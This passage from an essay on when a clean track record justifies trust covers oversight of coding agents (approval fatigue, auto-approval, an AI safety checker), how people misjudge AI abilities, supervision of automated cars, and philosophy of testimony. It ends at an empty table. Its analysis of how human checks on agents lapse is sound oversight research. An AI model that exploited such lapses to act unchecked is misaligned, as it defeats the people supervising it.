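People also stop checking programs, even though a program can't take offence. Some of the best recent data are about coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, run commands and change files on a user's computer. For most of its history, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval.

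Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code experience let it run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The rise was gradual, and Anthropic interprets it as "a steady accumulation of trust".

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic argues that these experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

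Some evidence supports this explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some people may have turned on automatic approval because they disliked the default setting, rather than because they had come to trust the agent more. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees who intervened less because the agent had improved were not necessarily complacent.

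But an interruption rate doesn't measure what share of mistakes a user catches, because it leaves out how many mistakes the agent made. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10% of turns, and the user stops it in half of those turns. The interruption rate is then 5%. With experience, the user sets harder tasks, the agent goes wrong in 30% of turns, and the user stops it in three out of ten of those. The interruption rate rises to 9%, even though the user now misses 70% of the mistakes instead of 50%. The published figures fit equally well with a user who has become better at catching mistakes.

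Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In the sample, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. New users may correct the agent partly by refusing permission, which could make their interruption rate look low. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to let it run from the start.

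Moving from approval to interruption also changes which failures a person can prevent. A user who reads a command before it runs can stop it from deleting a database, but a user who watches the agent work may not see the command until the database is gone. Interruption works better against slow failures, such as an hour spent on the wrong approach. But the user must still act in time, which some drivers of partly automated cars have failed to do even while watching the road.

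For most of what agents do, correcting a mistake afterward is probably good enough. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most mistakes could therefore be undone, so missing one does less harm and there is less reason to approve every step. These ratings came from Anthropic's own model, which had incomplete information about how customers used the agents. Rare actions can still account for much of the total risk if a single one does enough damage.

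Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission for individual steps but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The 97% figure does not prove that users were careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. To measure attention, researchers need to know what users do when a command is dangerous.

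Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks. One permission request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no actual harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. A second Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

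The fall from 17% to 5% fits the loop, in which people learn from dozens of harmless requests to expect the next one to be harmless too. Boredom could produce the same fall without any change in trust. People who get through 50 requests in a session may also be the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly, because it was using the study to argue for replacing these requests with its own automatic checks.

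Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command could not have harmed their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. With so little at stake, reading every request carefully may not have been worth the effort. A programmer whose own files were at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, though the study cannot show by how much.

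Still, a formal approval can be a very weak check. If Joan's glance at an invoice caught only 13.6% of mistakes, it would save her an average of 68 cents per invoice with the 5% clerk. That would not be worth $2 of her time, though it might be worth a few seconds. More importantly, she would learn little from it, since a hundred approvals that each had a 5% chance of catching a failure would teach her only about as much as five careful checks.

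Users can also make a lapse in checking permanent. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. A user who is tired of approving the same harmless command may have good reason to choose "don't ask again". But the choice still applies when the project or the stakes change, and the user no longer sees the requests that might have led them to reconsider.

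Experienced users check differently, and many of them approve fewer actions one by one. It is much less clear whether they catch fewer failures. One experienced programmer might automatically approve every request but read the finished code closely and test it thoroughly, while another might approve every request and skip the reading too. Both would have the same automatic approval rate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant mistakes in the finished work and compare how many each programmer found.

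Since August 2026, most individual and team users of Claude Code have had fewer actions to approve, because Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on those plans. A separate AI system now examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous. This spares people a task that many were doing badly, but it also gives them a second partner to rely on, the system that does the checking.

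## Records from easier tasks, lower stakes or an earlier partner

Suppose Joan has checked 500 invoices the clerk entered and found every one correct. Next month she may ask him to prepare the tax return or let him approve a $50,000 payment alone. Or he may leave, and a stranger may take over his job. Her record of the 500 invoices will still be accurate, but it comes from easier work, smaller temptations or another person.

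### From one task to another

Nobody can test a partner on everything, so people must generalise from the tasks they have seen. With other people, it works fairly well to assume that somebody who can do a hard task can usually do easier tasks of the same kind. An accountant who can combine the accounts of six companies can almost certainly add up a column of figures. If she adds it up wrong, her client has good reason to worry about the harder work too.

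Machines often break this rule. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people generalise from a language model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

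When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs left people's estimates unchanged, so people don't assume that a machine with one skill has every skill. But they were sometimes wrong about which skills go together. People who saw Meta's Llama-2 model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

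Vafa and colleagues give an example of how greater ability can lead to more mistakes. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Someone who sees it solve multivariable problems may give it all three kinds. With 100 problems of each kind, it will get 200 out of 300 right. The weaker model, given only arithmetic, will get 100 out of 100.

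Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well each model's right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, ranked first for a user who would rely on a model when success seemed more likely than not, but last for a user who wanted to be 99% sure. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high.

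The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model of people's beliefs. At these scores, people gave a wrong answer roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever language model it came from. The score also depends little on how many answers a model gets wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer wrong. A safer conclusion is that seeing one answer did little to help people predict where any of the models would fail.

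In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge machines by what humans find hard. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests to adults and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, even the easiest.

In a second experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected fewer correct answers on problems that humans find hard, though the effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT. People who saw ChatGPT fail an easy problem lost more confidence in it than people who saw it fail a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised confidence more than success on an easy one. Both reactions would be sensible with a human partner, but for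 this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

More experience corrected the mistake for most people but not for all. In another experiment, 117 participants handed 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% gave it all 20 problems, which would produce an average of 1.2 fewer correct answers than the best strategy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did.

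Bad luck may explain some of these mistakes, but it doesn't explain why 34% of people made the mistake with one presentation and 15% with the other. Somebody who tried the humans and the AI 15 times each on easy problems would have about a 17% chance of seeing the AI do better, and that should have been equally common with both presentations. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a humanlike machine encourages people to expect humanlike strengths and weaknesses.

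The same expectation can make people give up on a good machine. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on baby food. Neither answer helps, but the second seems much stranger. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Yet the same chatbot had made both kinds of mistake, and most of its answers were very useful.

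Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so the particular weaknesses are out of date. People's habit of generalizing from one ability to another may last longer. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

The habit does no harm where the same things are hard for machines and people. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this similarity for dilemmas in content moderation, or deciding what a website should remove. Research on images is mixed. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict which pictures an AI would misclassify, and others in which its mistakes baffled them. Someone who has seen a machine do only one kind of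 task cannot tell from that experience whether its other abilities follow the human pattern.

### Hazards that have not come up yet

A driver who watches a car steer itself sees almost everything it does, so its failures are easy to detect, but half an hour on a quiet road presents few kinds of problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to deal with themselves.

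The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibilities, and reminders to pay attention kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand in time that they needed to act, apparently because they expected the car to act.

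Thirty minutes of smooth driving is good evidence that a car can follow another car, but almost no evidence that it will stop for an object it can't sense. The two tasks feel like one because the driver calls both "driving", just as Peter might call payroll and tax "the books".

The crashes don't show how much of this expectation came from the half hour, because all 76 drivers had the same 30 minutes and 55 of them did not crash. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) found in a test of the same design that drivers with high trust were more likely to crash, but some of them may have had that trust before the test. The drivers who crashed had also behaved differently beforehand. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson) found that drivers who looked at the road less, or were slow to respond to reminders, had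 a higher risk of crashing.

Longer experience does not seem to make overconfidence steadily worse. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took several drives with a reliable system. Their trust rose slightly in the early sessions and then levelled off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 reacted only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were speeding, but only two hit the obstacle. That is a smaller share than in the 30-minute experiments, although the hazards were too different for a close comparison.

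Doing nothing can also be the right response. *Do you trust me?* describes drivers who had spent a couple of hours in an automated car on public roads. When a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved to avoid it, most of them did not intervene. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, though some drivers may not have had time to react. These drivers behaved much like those who crashed on the test track, but their car could handle the hazard.

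People can also disregard experience that does apply to a new task. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a 2016 paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room. For some, it first went to the wrong room and circled twice, and for others it stopped and a researcher said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had used to come in.

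Robinette reported that all of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Its earlier mistakes were a good reason for doubt, because finding a conference room and finding an exit both require it to navigate the building. Perhaps the volunteers thought that a machine built for emergencies might find exits well even if it was bad at finding conference rooms.

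This experiment is not evidence that long experience creates trust, because the volunteers had known the robot for only a few minutes and had mostly seen it perform badly. They may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers suggest that time pressure may have led the volunteers to see the robot as an authority figure.

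### Small orders before a large one

Even when the task stays the same, a larger sum of money can change how a partner behaves. Suppose a man has delivered 200 orders of supplies to Joan over two years, each worth about $100, and she has checked every one. She now wants to pay him $20,000 in advance for a single order. He may be honest, or he may have filled the small orders to win her trust, planning to keep the money when a large one came.

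An honest supplier and an opportunist would both have delivered all 200 orders, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If Joan thought when they met that there was a 5% chance he was an opportunist, she should still think so. The deliveries do show that he is competent, since a supplier who bungled 5% of his orders would have had less than a 1 in 28,000 chance of such a run. Joan may easily mistake this evidence of competence for evidence of honesty.

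But the ratio is exactly 1 only if an opportunist would be certain to make all the small deliveries. He could have kept Joan's $100 on any of them, and an impatient thief would have. Suppose an opportunist has a 2% chance of doing this on each order. Fewer than 2% of opportunists would then deliver all 200 orders, so the ratio would be about 57 and Joan's suspicion should fall from 5% to about 0.1%. The supplier may also be losing money on the deliveries. If he loses $150 on each order, perhaps because he undercuts everyone to attract customers, he has lost $30,000 by now, and no sensible thief would spend that much to steal $20,000.

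How much the small orders count as evidence therefore depends on what they cost the supplier, and most suppliers profit from small orders. An opportunist who earns $20 on each of 200 orders makes $4,000 while he waits. He can also build trust with many customers at once.

The argument from cost applies only to people who planned the theft from the start. A supplier who was honest through all 200 orders may fall into debt in the spring, and $20,000 would then tempt him in a way that $100 never did. Because he filled the small orders honestly, they cost him no more than they would have cost anyone else. Most perpetrators in ACFE's fraud cases had no known history of fraud, which fits this pattern.

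*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) mentions a case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805 on the auction site eBay. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

As one remedy, Jøsang and Ismail propose giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. If Joan counted each order in proportion to its value, her 200 small orders would weigh as much as one order of $20,000. With the usual starting estimate of one half, given a weight of two, she would put the supplier's reliability at 67% instead of 99.5%. This is only a rule of thumb. It lowers her estimate of an honest supplier just as much, and it still counts an opportunist's small orders as one large delivery that he never made.

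People do become more careful when they can see that the stakes have risen. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had participants drive an automated car in a simulator, first at low risk and then at high risk. On the riskier drive, participants reported less trust, watched the system more and took over more often, even though they had more experience of it. Higher stakes are harder to notice in a large order from a familiar supplier than on a dangerous road, because the order comes with the same letterhead and friendly phone call as the small ones.

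### Madoff's investors

Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran one of the largest known Ponzi schemes, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, until his arrest in December 2008. For years his clients received statements that listed trades and steady profits, and when they asked for some of their money, he paid it.

The statements were no evidence of trading, because Madoff's own firm produced them and could list whatever trades it liked. The payments were real money, so they ruled out a thief who takes the deposits and disappears. But an honest fund and a Ponzi scheme both pay on request while they have cash, so investors could not tell from the payments where the money had come from.

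Suppose 100 investors have each put in $100,000, and each withdraws $10,000 a year. Ten new investors at the same amount would cover the first year's withdrawals, even if the operator had already spent the original $10 million. The scheme fails when too many people want their money at once, and a client can't test for that by withdrawing a little. Madoff's prompt payments also attracted new deposits, which brought in more than the payments cost him until the deposits dried up. The payments were therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a supplier's expensive deliveries.

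An investor could also have taken comfort from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms and had examined Madoff's. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection with Madoff or his family had influenced the staff who worked on those examinations. But the SEC had received what the Inspector General called "more than ample information in the form of detailed and substantive complaints" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009), which justified a thorough examination of whether the firm was a Ponzi scheme.

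These examinations missed a very large fraud, so passing them was weak evidence of honesty. The complaints were much better evidence. If a detailed complaint is five times as likely when there is fraud as when there isn't, another ten years of punctual payments would hardly offset it, because each payment is about equally likely either way.

### When the partner has changed

Jøsang and Ismail point out that a dishonest seller can escape a bad record by changing his name. A partner can also change while keeping the same name. A bookkeeping firm may send a new person every year, and even the same person can change through illness, debt or boredom. Dreyfuss and Raux left out problems that relied on pictures because ChatGPT could not read them in August 2023. An update then gave it that ability.

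If old outcomes describe a partner who no longer exists, they should count for less. The usual method is to multiply the weight of every past outcome by a number between 0 and 1, written λ (lambda), each time a new outcome arrives. With λ = 0.9, the latest task counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. However long the series continues, the total can't exceed

1 / (1 − λ)

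which is 10 when λ is 0.9. A record of a thousand tasks then weighs no more than ten recent ones.

The table shows the effect on Joan's estimate of a clerk's reliability, again with a starting estimate of one half and a weight of two. She checks 50 invoices and finds them all correct. Then somebody else takes over without her knowledge and gets the next five wrong.

| λ | Most the record can weigh | Estimate after 50 successes | Estimate after five failures follow |
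|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | No limit | 98% | 89% |
| 0.99 | 100 tasks | 98% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 10 tasks | 92% | 57% |
| 0.7 | About 3 tasks | 81% | 29% |

Without discounting, Joan still thinks a clerk who has got five invoices wrong in a row is 89% reliable. With λ = 0.7, she notices the change quickly, but she never trusted the first clerk as much as he deserved.

Jøsang and Ismail recommend choosing λ according to how fast the partner is likely to change. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) discusses a more specific rule by Buchegger and colleagues, which sets λ to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of tasks over which the partner's behaviour stays the same. If a clerk typically handles 100 invoices before someone replaces him, λ should be 0.99. But the rule doesn't include a way to estimate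 m. Joan can look up how often the agency changes its staff, though not how often a reliable clerk becomes careless.

The answer also depends on what counts as a step. If the clerk enters 100 invoices a day and Joan applies λ = 0.9 after each one, the morning's invoices will carry almost no weight by the afternoon. If she applies the same λ once a year, after an audit, that audit will still carry about a third of its original weight ten years later.

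ElSalamouny and colleagues observe that discounting is a mistake if the partner has not changed, because it throws away good evidence. Forgetting too fast also makes high confidence impossible. With λ = 0.9, Joan's estimate of the failure rate can never fall below about 8%, so even with a perfect clerk she would never reach the 2% at which she stops checking. She would need a λ of at least about 0.98 to stop.

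A heavily discounted estimate also changes a lot in response to little evidence. In an example by ElSalamouny and colleagues, a partner succeeds five times and then fails once. The estimate after the failure is 75% without discounting but just under 50% with λ = 0.5, about the same as for a partner with no record.

Old failures lose weight as quickly as old successes. With λ = 0.9, a theft 50 orders ago counts for about half of one percent of a new one. This is sensible if new owners have taken over the supplier's business, but dangerous if the same man still runs it. An opportunist who knew his customers judged him this way could steal, fill a few dozen small orders and steal again.

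ElSalamouny and colleagues compared discounting with a method that treats the partner as switching between hidden states, such as reliable and unreliable, and found that the accuracy of discounting depends heavily on how stable those states are. Gradual forgetting is also a poor fit when Joan knows the date of a change. If the clerk left on Friday, his 500 correct invoices are not direct evidence about the person who starts on Monday, though they may show that the agency chooses people well.

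After a software update, the old record usually keeps some of its value, because much of the program stays the same. Joan might decide that 500 clean invoices from the old version are worth 50 from the new one, which would lower her estimate from 99.8% to 98%. The factor of one tenth is a guess, and to improve it she would need to know what the developers had changed. She also has to know that there was an update. Many programs install updates overnight, and their users go on adding new results to the old version's record.

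## When trust is justified

A clean record can mislead because nobody saw the failures, or because the partner has since changed. To judge how far to rely on such a record, someone can ask whether they would have found out and stopped trusting the partner if the partner had been unreliable. Peter would not have found out, because nobody looks at his books. Another manager might receive an audit report that shows money missing but keep trusting the bookkeeper because she decides that the auditor misread the figures.

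Suppose each yearly audit has a 30% chance of exposing a thief in Joan's firm, and that she would dismiss him at once if he were exposed. After five audits, a thief would have only a 17% chance of still having her trust, while an honest bookkeeper would almost certainly have it. For a friend who knows only that Joan still trusts her bookkeeper, her trust is therefore evidence of his honesty, with a likelihood ratio of about 6. If she would explain away half of the bad audits, a thief would keep her trust 44% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 2.3. Peter's friends can learn nothing about honesty from his trust, since a thief would certainly still have it.

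The answer also depends on the kind of failure. Joan would probably have found out about careless arithmetic but perhaps not about skilful forgery, so she has to ask about each separately.

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition for knowledge, that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Critics objected that this is too strict, and the same objection applies to trust. Suppose a patient meets her surgeon for the first time, and only one licensed surgeon in 500 is incompetent. If her surgeon were incompetent, she would not know. Her trust is therefore blind by the definition used here, yet she is right to be 99.8% confident that her surgeon is competent. Her confidence rests on the licensing statistics, so whether it is justified depends on whether anyone would have noticed if the board had been licensing incompetent surgeons.

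The counterfactual test therefore shows whether experience with a partner has added anything to the starting estimate, but not whether that estimate was reasonable.

### Trust caused by trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines justified, or "warranted", trust in an AI system as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to do what the person trusts it to do. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers would measure people's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. The experiments with advisers that were always right or always wrong came close to this procedure, and students' reliance followed the adviser's record only when the students got feedback.

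Their main example is a program with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the two often go together. But if a user trusts the program because of its interface, they would keep trusting it however badly the model was damaged, so their trust is unwarranted. It remains unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails.

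An attractive interface can still be evidence that a program is good. Suppose 80% of good programs have one and 40% of bad programs do. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a user who began with even odds should become 67% confident that the program is good. Under Jacovi and Miller's procedure, this trust would be unwarranted, because the procedure changes the model and leaves the interface alone. The user's inference is reasonable, but developers who learn that people judge programs by their looks can make bad programs attractive too, which lowers the ratio towards 1.

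Jacovi and Miller describe two ways a trustworthy system can earn warranted trust. One is through its reasoning, if the user can follow it and has some idea of what good reasoning would be. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies, even if the patient couldn't follow the studies. The other is through its behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. A history counts only if the evaluation method is itself trustworthy, meaning that only a system able to do the job could pass. Peter's sixty summaries don't meet this condition because a thief could have written them all.

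### Separate grounds for ability and honesty

A bookkeeper has to be both able and willing to do the work, and evidence of one may not be evidence of the other. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust consists of several beliefs: that the partner is competent, intends to do the task, will stick to that intention and will have the opportunity to carry it out. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of these beliefs.

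Suppose Peter is 99% sure that his bookkeeper has what he needs to do the work, 95% sure of his ability, 90% sure that he intends to do it honestly and 95% sure that he won't change his mind. The product is 80%. If good work made Peter completely certain of the bookkeeper's ability, the product would rise only to 85%, because the work showed nothing about his intentions. The multiplication assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is often wrong. An honest bookkeeper who lacks the skill for a task may ask for help, so his honesty partly makes up for his lack of ability.

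Dividing trust in this way also shows which information is relevant. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine a father worried about the boy who will accompany his daughter. The father will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than for the probability that the boy will attack her. He won't care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of the boy's car.

They call the part of trust that has no evidence behind it "faith". They also point out that a person should stop collecting evidence when more of it would not be worth the time and money it takes. By this standard, a tourist who asks the way to a museum needs far less evidence than an employer who hands over the company's bank account.

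### Believing people without checking

Evidentialists hold that trust in a partner requires evidence about that partner. Clifford's argument about the shipowner is an early example. In a more recent version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Russell Hardin, a rational person estimates how likely a partner is to be trustworthy and corrects the estimate as evidence arrives. This agrees with common sense when the stakes are high, but nobody could do it for everything. Someone who heard 200 claims a day would need almost 17 hours to check them at five minutes each.

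Checking also tends to rely on what other people say. Someone can confirm her date of birth by looking at her birth certificate, but another person wrote it. The philosopher Tony Coady argued that we depend on testimony almost everywhere, and used this to challenge David Hume's view that we learn to trust reports by seeing that they usually match the facts. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains that Coady considers testimony a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory. Nobody has to prove that her eyes work before she believes what she sees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists a related argument, that a person's own observations are too few to justify all the testimony he accepts.

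Tyler Burge defends a similar default, that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless they have stronger reasons not to (Graham, 2018, *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*). Burge thinks reason alone can establish this principle, roughly because an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational source, and reason normally leads towards truth. But a rational person can have excellent reasons to lie, and Graham also has significant doubts about the argument.

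If Coady and Burge are right, Peter was entitled to believe his bookkeeper's first summary before he had any experience of the man. So the entitlement can't explain why he should be more confident after the sixtieth. It also lapses when there are strong reasons for doubt, and someone might argue that the bookkeeper's sole, unchecked control of the money is such a reason.

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker argues that listeners should keep assessing whether a speaker is trustworthy rather than simply assume it. They should use what they already know and watch for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Her view answers the objection that nobody can check everything, because a listener needs to judge only this speaker on this subject, and can do so during the conversation.

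People are bad at telling when a speaker is lying. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, reviewed research on lie detection and concluded that listeners who monitor speakers do about as well as those who trust them blindly. They end up with true beliefs about as often, and are about as likely to be people who would have believed the speaker even if the statement had been false. *Deception detection research* gives examples of philosophers who had assumed that monitoring works better. Jennifer Lackey, for instance, wrote that ordinary adults have plenty of evidence that nervousness and a lack of eye contact are signs of unreliability.

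When students in one study questioned one another about risky behaviour, they believed 70% of the true answers and 66% of the lies, so an impression of honesty was very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If 95 of every 100 statements are true, a listener with the same ability who accepts only what sounds honest will be right about 68 times, compared with 95 if he believed everything. Among the statements he accepts, the share that are true rises only from 95% to 95.3%. Less suspicious listeners would reject fewer truths but gain equally little from watching someone's face.

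These results do not count against everything Fricker recommends, because a listener can also compare a statement with what he already knows. If Peter's bookkeeper says that he spent Tuesday at the bank, and Peter knows that the bank was closed that day, Peter has a reason to doubt him that watching his eye contact would not have revealed. This check requires knowledge of the subject, and people often rely on a partner because they lack that knowledge.

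In 2001, Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. If one accountant tells Joan that she owes $9,000 in tax and another says that she owes nothing, she may not be able to judge their arguments. But she can find out that the second earns a fee from the tax scheme he recommends. She can also ask other accountants, though ten who rely on the same newsletter are little better evidence than one.

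Joan can use a track record only if she can tell which past claims were correct. Goldman replied that non-experts can check some claims that only experts can make. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Likewise, Joan can see whether the tax office accepted an accountant's earlier returns, though acceptance is weak evidence if the office rarely examines returns.

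### Trust that goes beyond the evidence

Some philosophers think that requiring evidence misunderstands trust. Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to count on that person's goodwill. This explains why a friend who breaks a promise betrays us, while an alarm clock that breaks only disappoints us. Karen Jones treats trust as optimism about another person that directs attention as an emotion does. A daughter who trusts her mother notices whatever justifies that trust, just as an angry daughter notices whatever justifies her anger. Arnon Keren adds that trusting people means accepting reasons not to take precautions against them.

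If Karen Jones is right about how trust works, people who trust deeply may keep trusting despite evidence of failure. The evidence they overlook may still be important, so there is reason to collect evidence before trust becomes strong, or to let someone else look at it.

C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude that people can take towards objects as well as other people. A climber halfway up a cliff trusts her rope in this sense, because she has stopped asking whether it will hold. She has good reason to stop asking, since she needs her attention for the next handhold. Her unquestioning trust also rests on good evidence if she inspected the rope that morning and would have thrown it away had it been frayed. People in lifts don't think about the cables either, but their trust is justified if an inspector checks them and would close a dangerous lift.

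*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar account of trust by Ferrario and others. A doctor new to a diagnostic system keeps revising her opinion of it as she sees how it performs. She trusts it once she stops collecting information and just uses it. Whether her trust is justified depends on what she learned before she stopped, and on whether the system and her patients have stayed the same since.

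Trust can also be valuable for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A patient in an emergency room may stay calmer if he trusts the doctors, and a woman may need to trust her brother to stay close to him. Some philosophers think such benefits can make trust rational. Pamela Hieronymi disagrees, because the benefits of believing that someone is trustworthy give no reason to think the belief is true. If someone offered Peter $1,000 to believe that his bookkeeper was honest, he would have a reason to want that belief but no more evidence for it. He can pursue the benefits of trust without the belief, for instance by speaking politely to the bookkeeper while having the books audited.

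Trust is sometimes justified partly because it makes the other person more reliable. Parents may lend a teenager the car in the hope that their trust will make him more responsible. Suppose he would return it on time 60% of the time if they showed doubt and 80% of the time if they showed trust. If they show trust, they are justified in being 80% confident that he will return it on time. Victoria McGeer defends this kind of trust, which involves hoping that the other person will live up to it. But it works only if that person is likely to respond well, and a thief could take advantage of it.

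A partner can also use the value of trust to pressure someone, for example by saying, "If you trusted me, you wouldn't ask to see the receipts." Origgi (2009), in *The Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful*, argues that such pressure does not create a duty to trust. She imagines an American president telling Congress that Iran has stopped its nuclear programme because its leader gave him his word. Congress would rightly ask for evidence, however sincere the conversation was.

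### What friends owe each other

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud argue that friendship makes demands on what people believe. On Stroud's account, a good friend who hears something damaging about the other will examine the story more critically than a stranger would and look harder for an innocent explanation. If so, being a good friend may sometimes require believing more than the evidence supports.

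Some of this partiality may just reflect better evidence. Suppose a man's employer accuses him of theft, and such an accusation is 20 times as likely if he is guilty. A stranger who thought there was a 10% chance that he was a thief before the accusation should now think there is a 69% chance. An old friend has seen him return a wallet full of cash when he thought nobody was watching, and has other evidence of the same kind. If that evidence had lowered the friend's estimate to 1% before the accusation, the estimate should now be only 17%, and the two would be right to disagree. But if the friendship has consisted of 20 years of fishing trips, on which there was nothing to steal, the friend should be about as suspicious as the stranger.

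Looking hard for an innocent explanation can also help, since an employer may have jumped to conclusions. But a loyal and imaginative friend could probably find one whether or not the man was guilty, so finding one proves little. It becomes evidence only if the friend tests it, for example by asking whether the missing money turned up in another account.

The man's friend can be loyal without being certain of his innocence. The friend can visit him, help him find a lawyer, refuse to gossip and insist that people hear his side. Loyalty doesn't require the friend to recommend him as treasurer of the fishing club while the case is open.

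### Five cases

The table compares how the main positions would treat five partners. The last column applies the counterfactual test.

| Partner | Evidence about this partner required | Trust by default | Default trust rejected, alertness required | Would you have found out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
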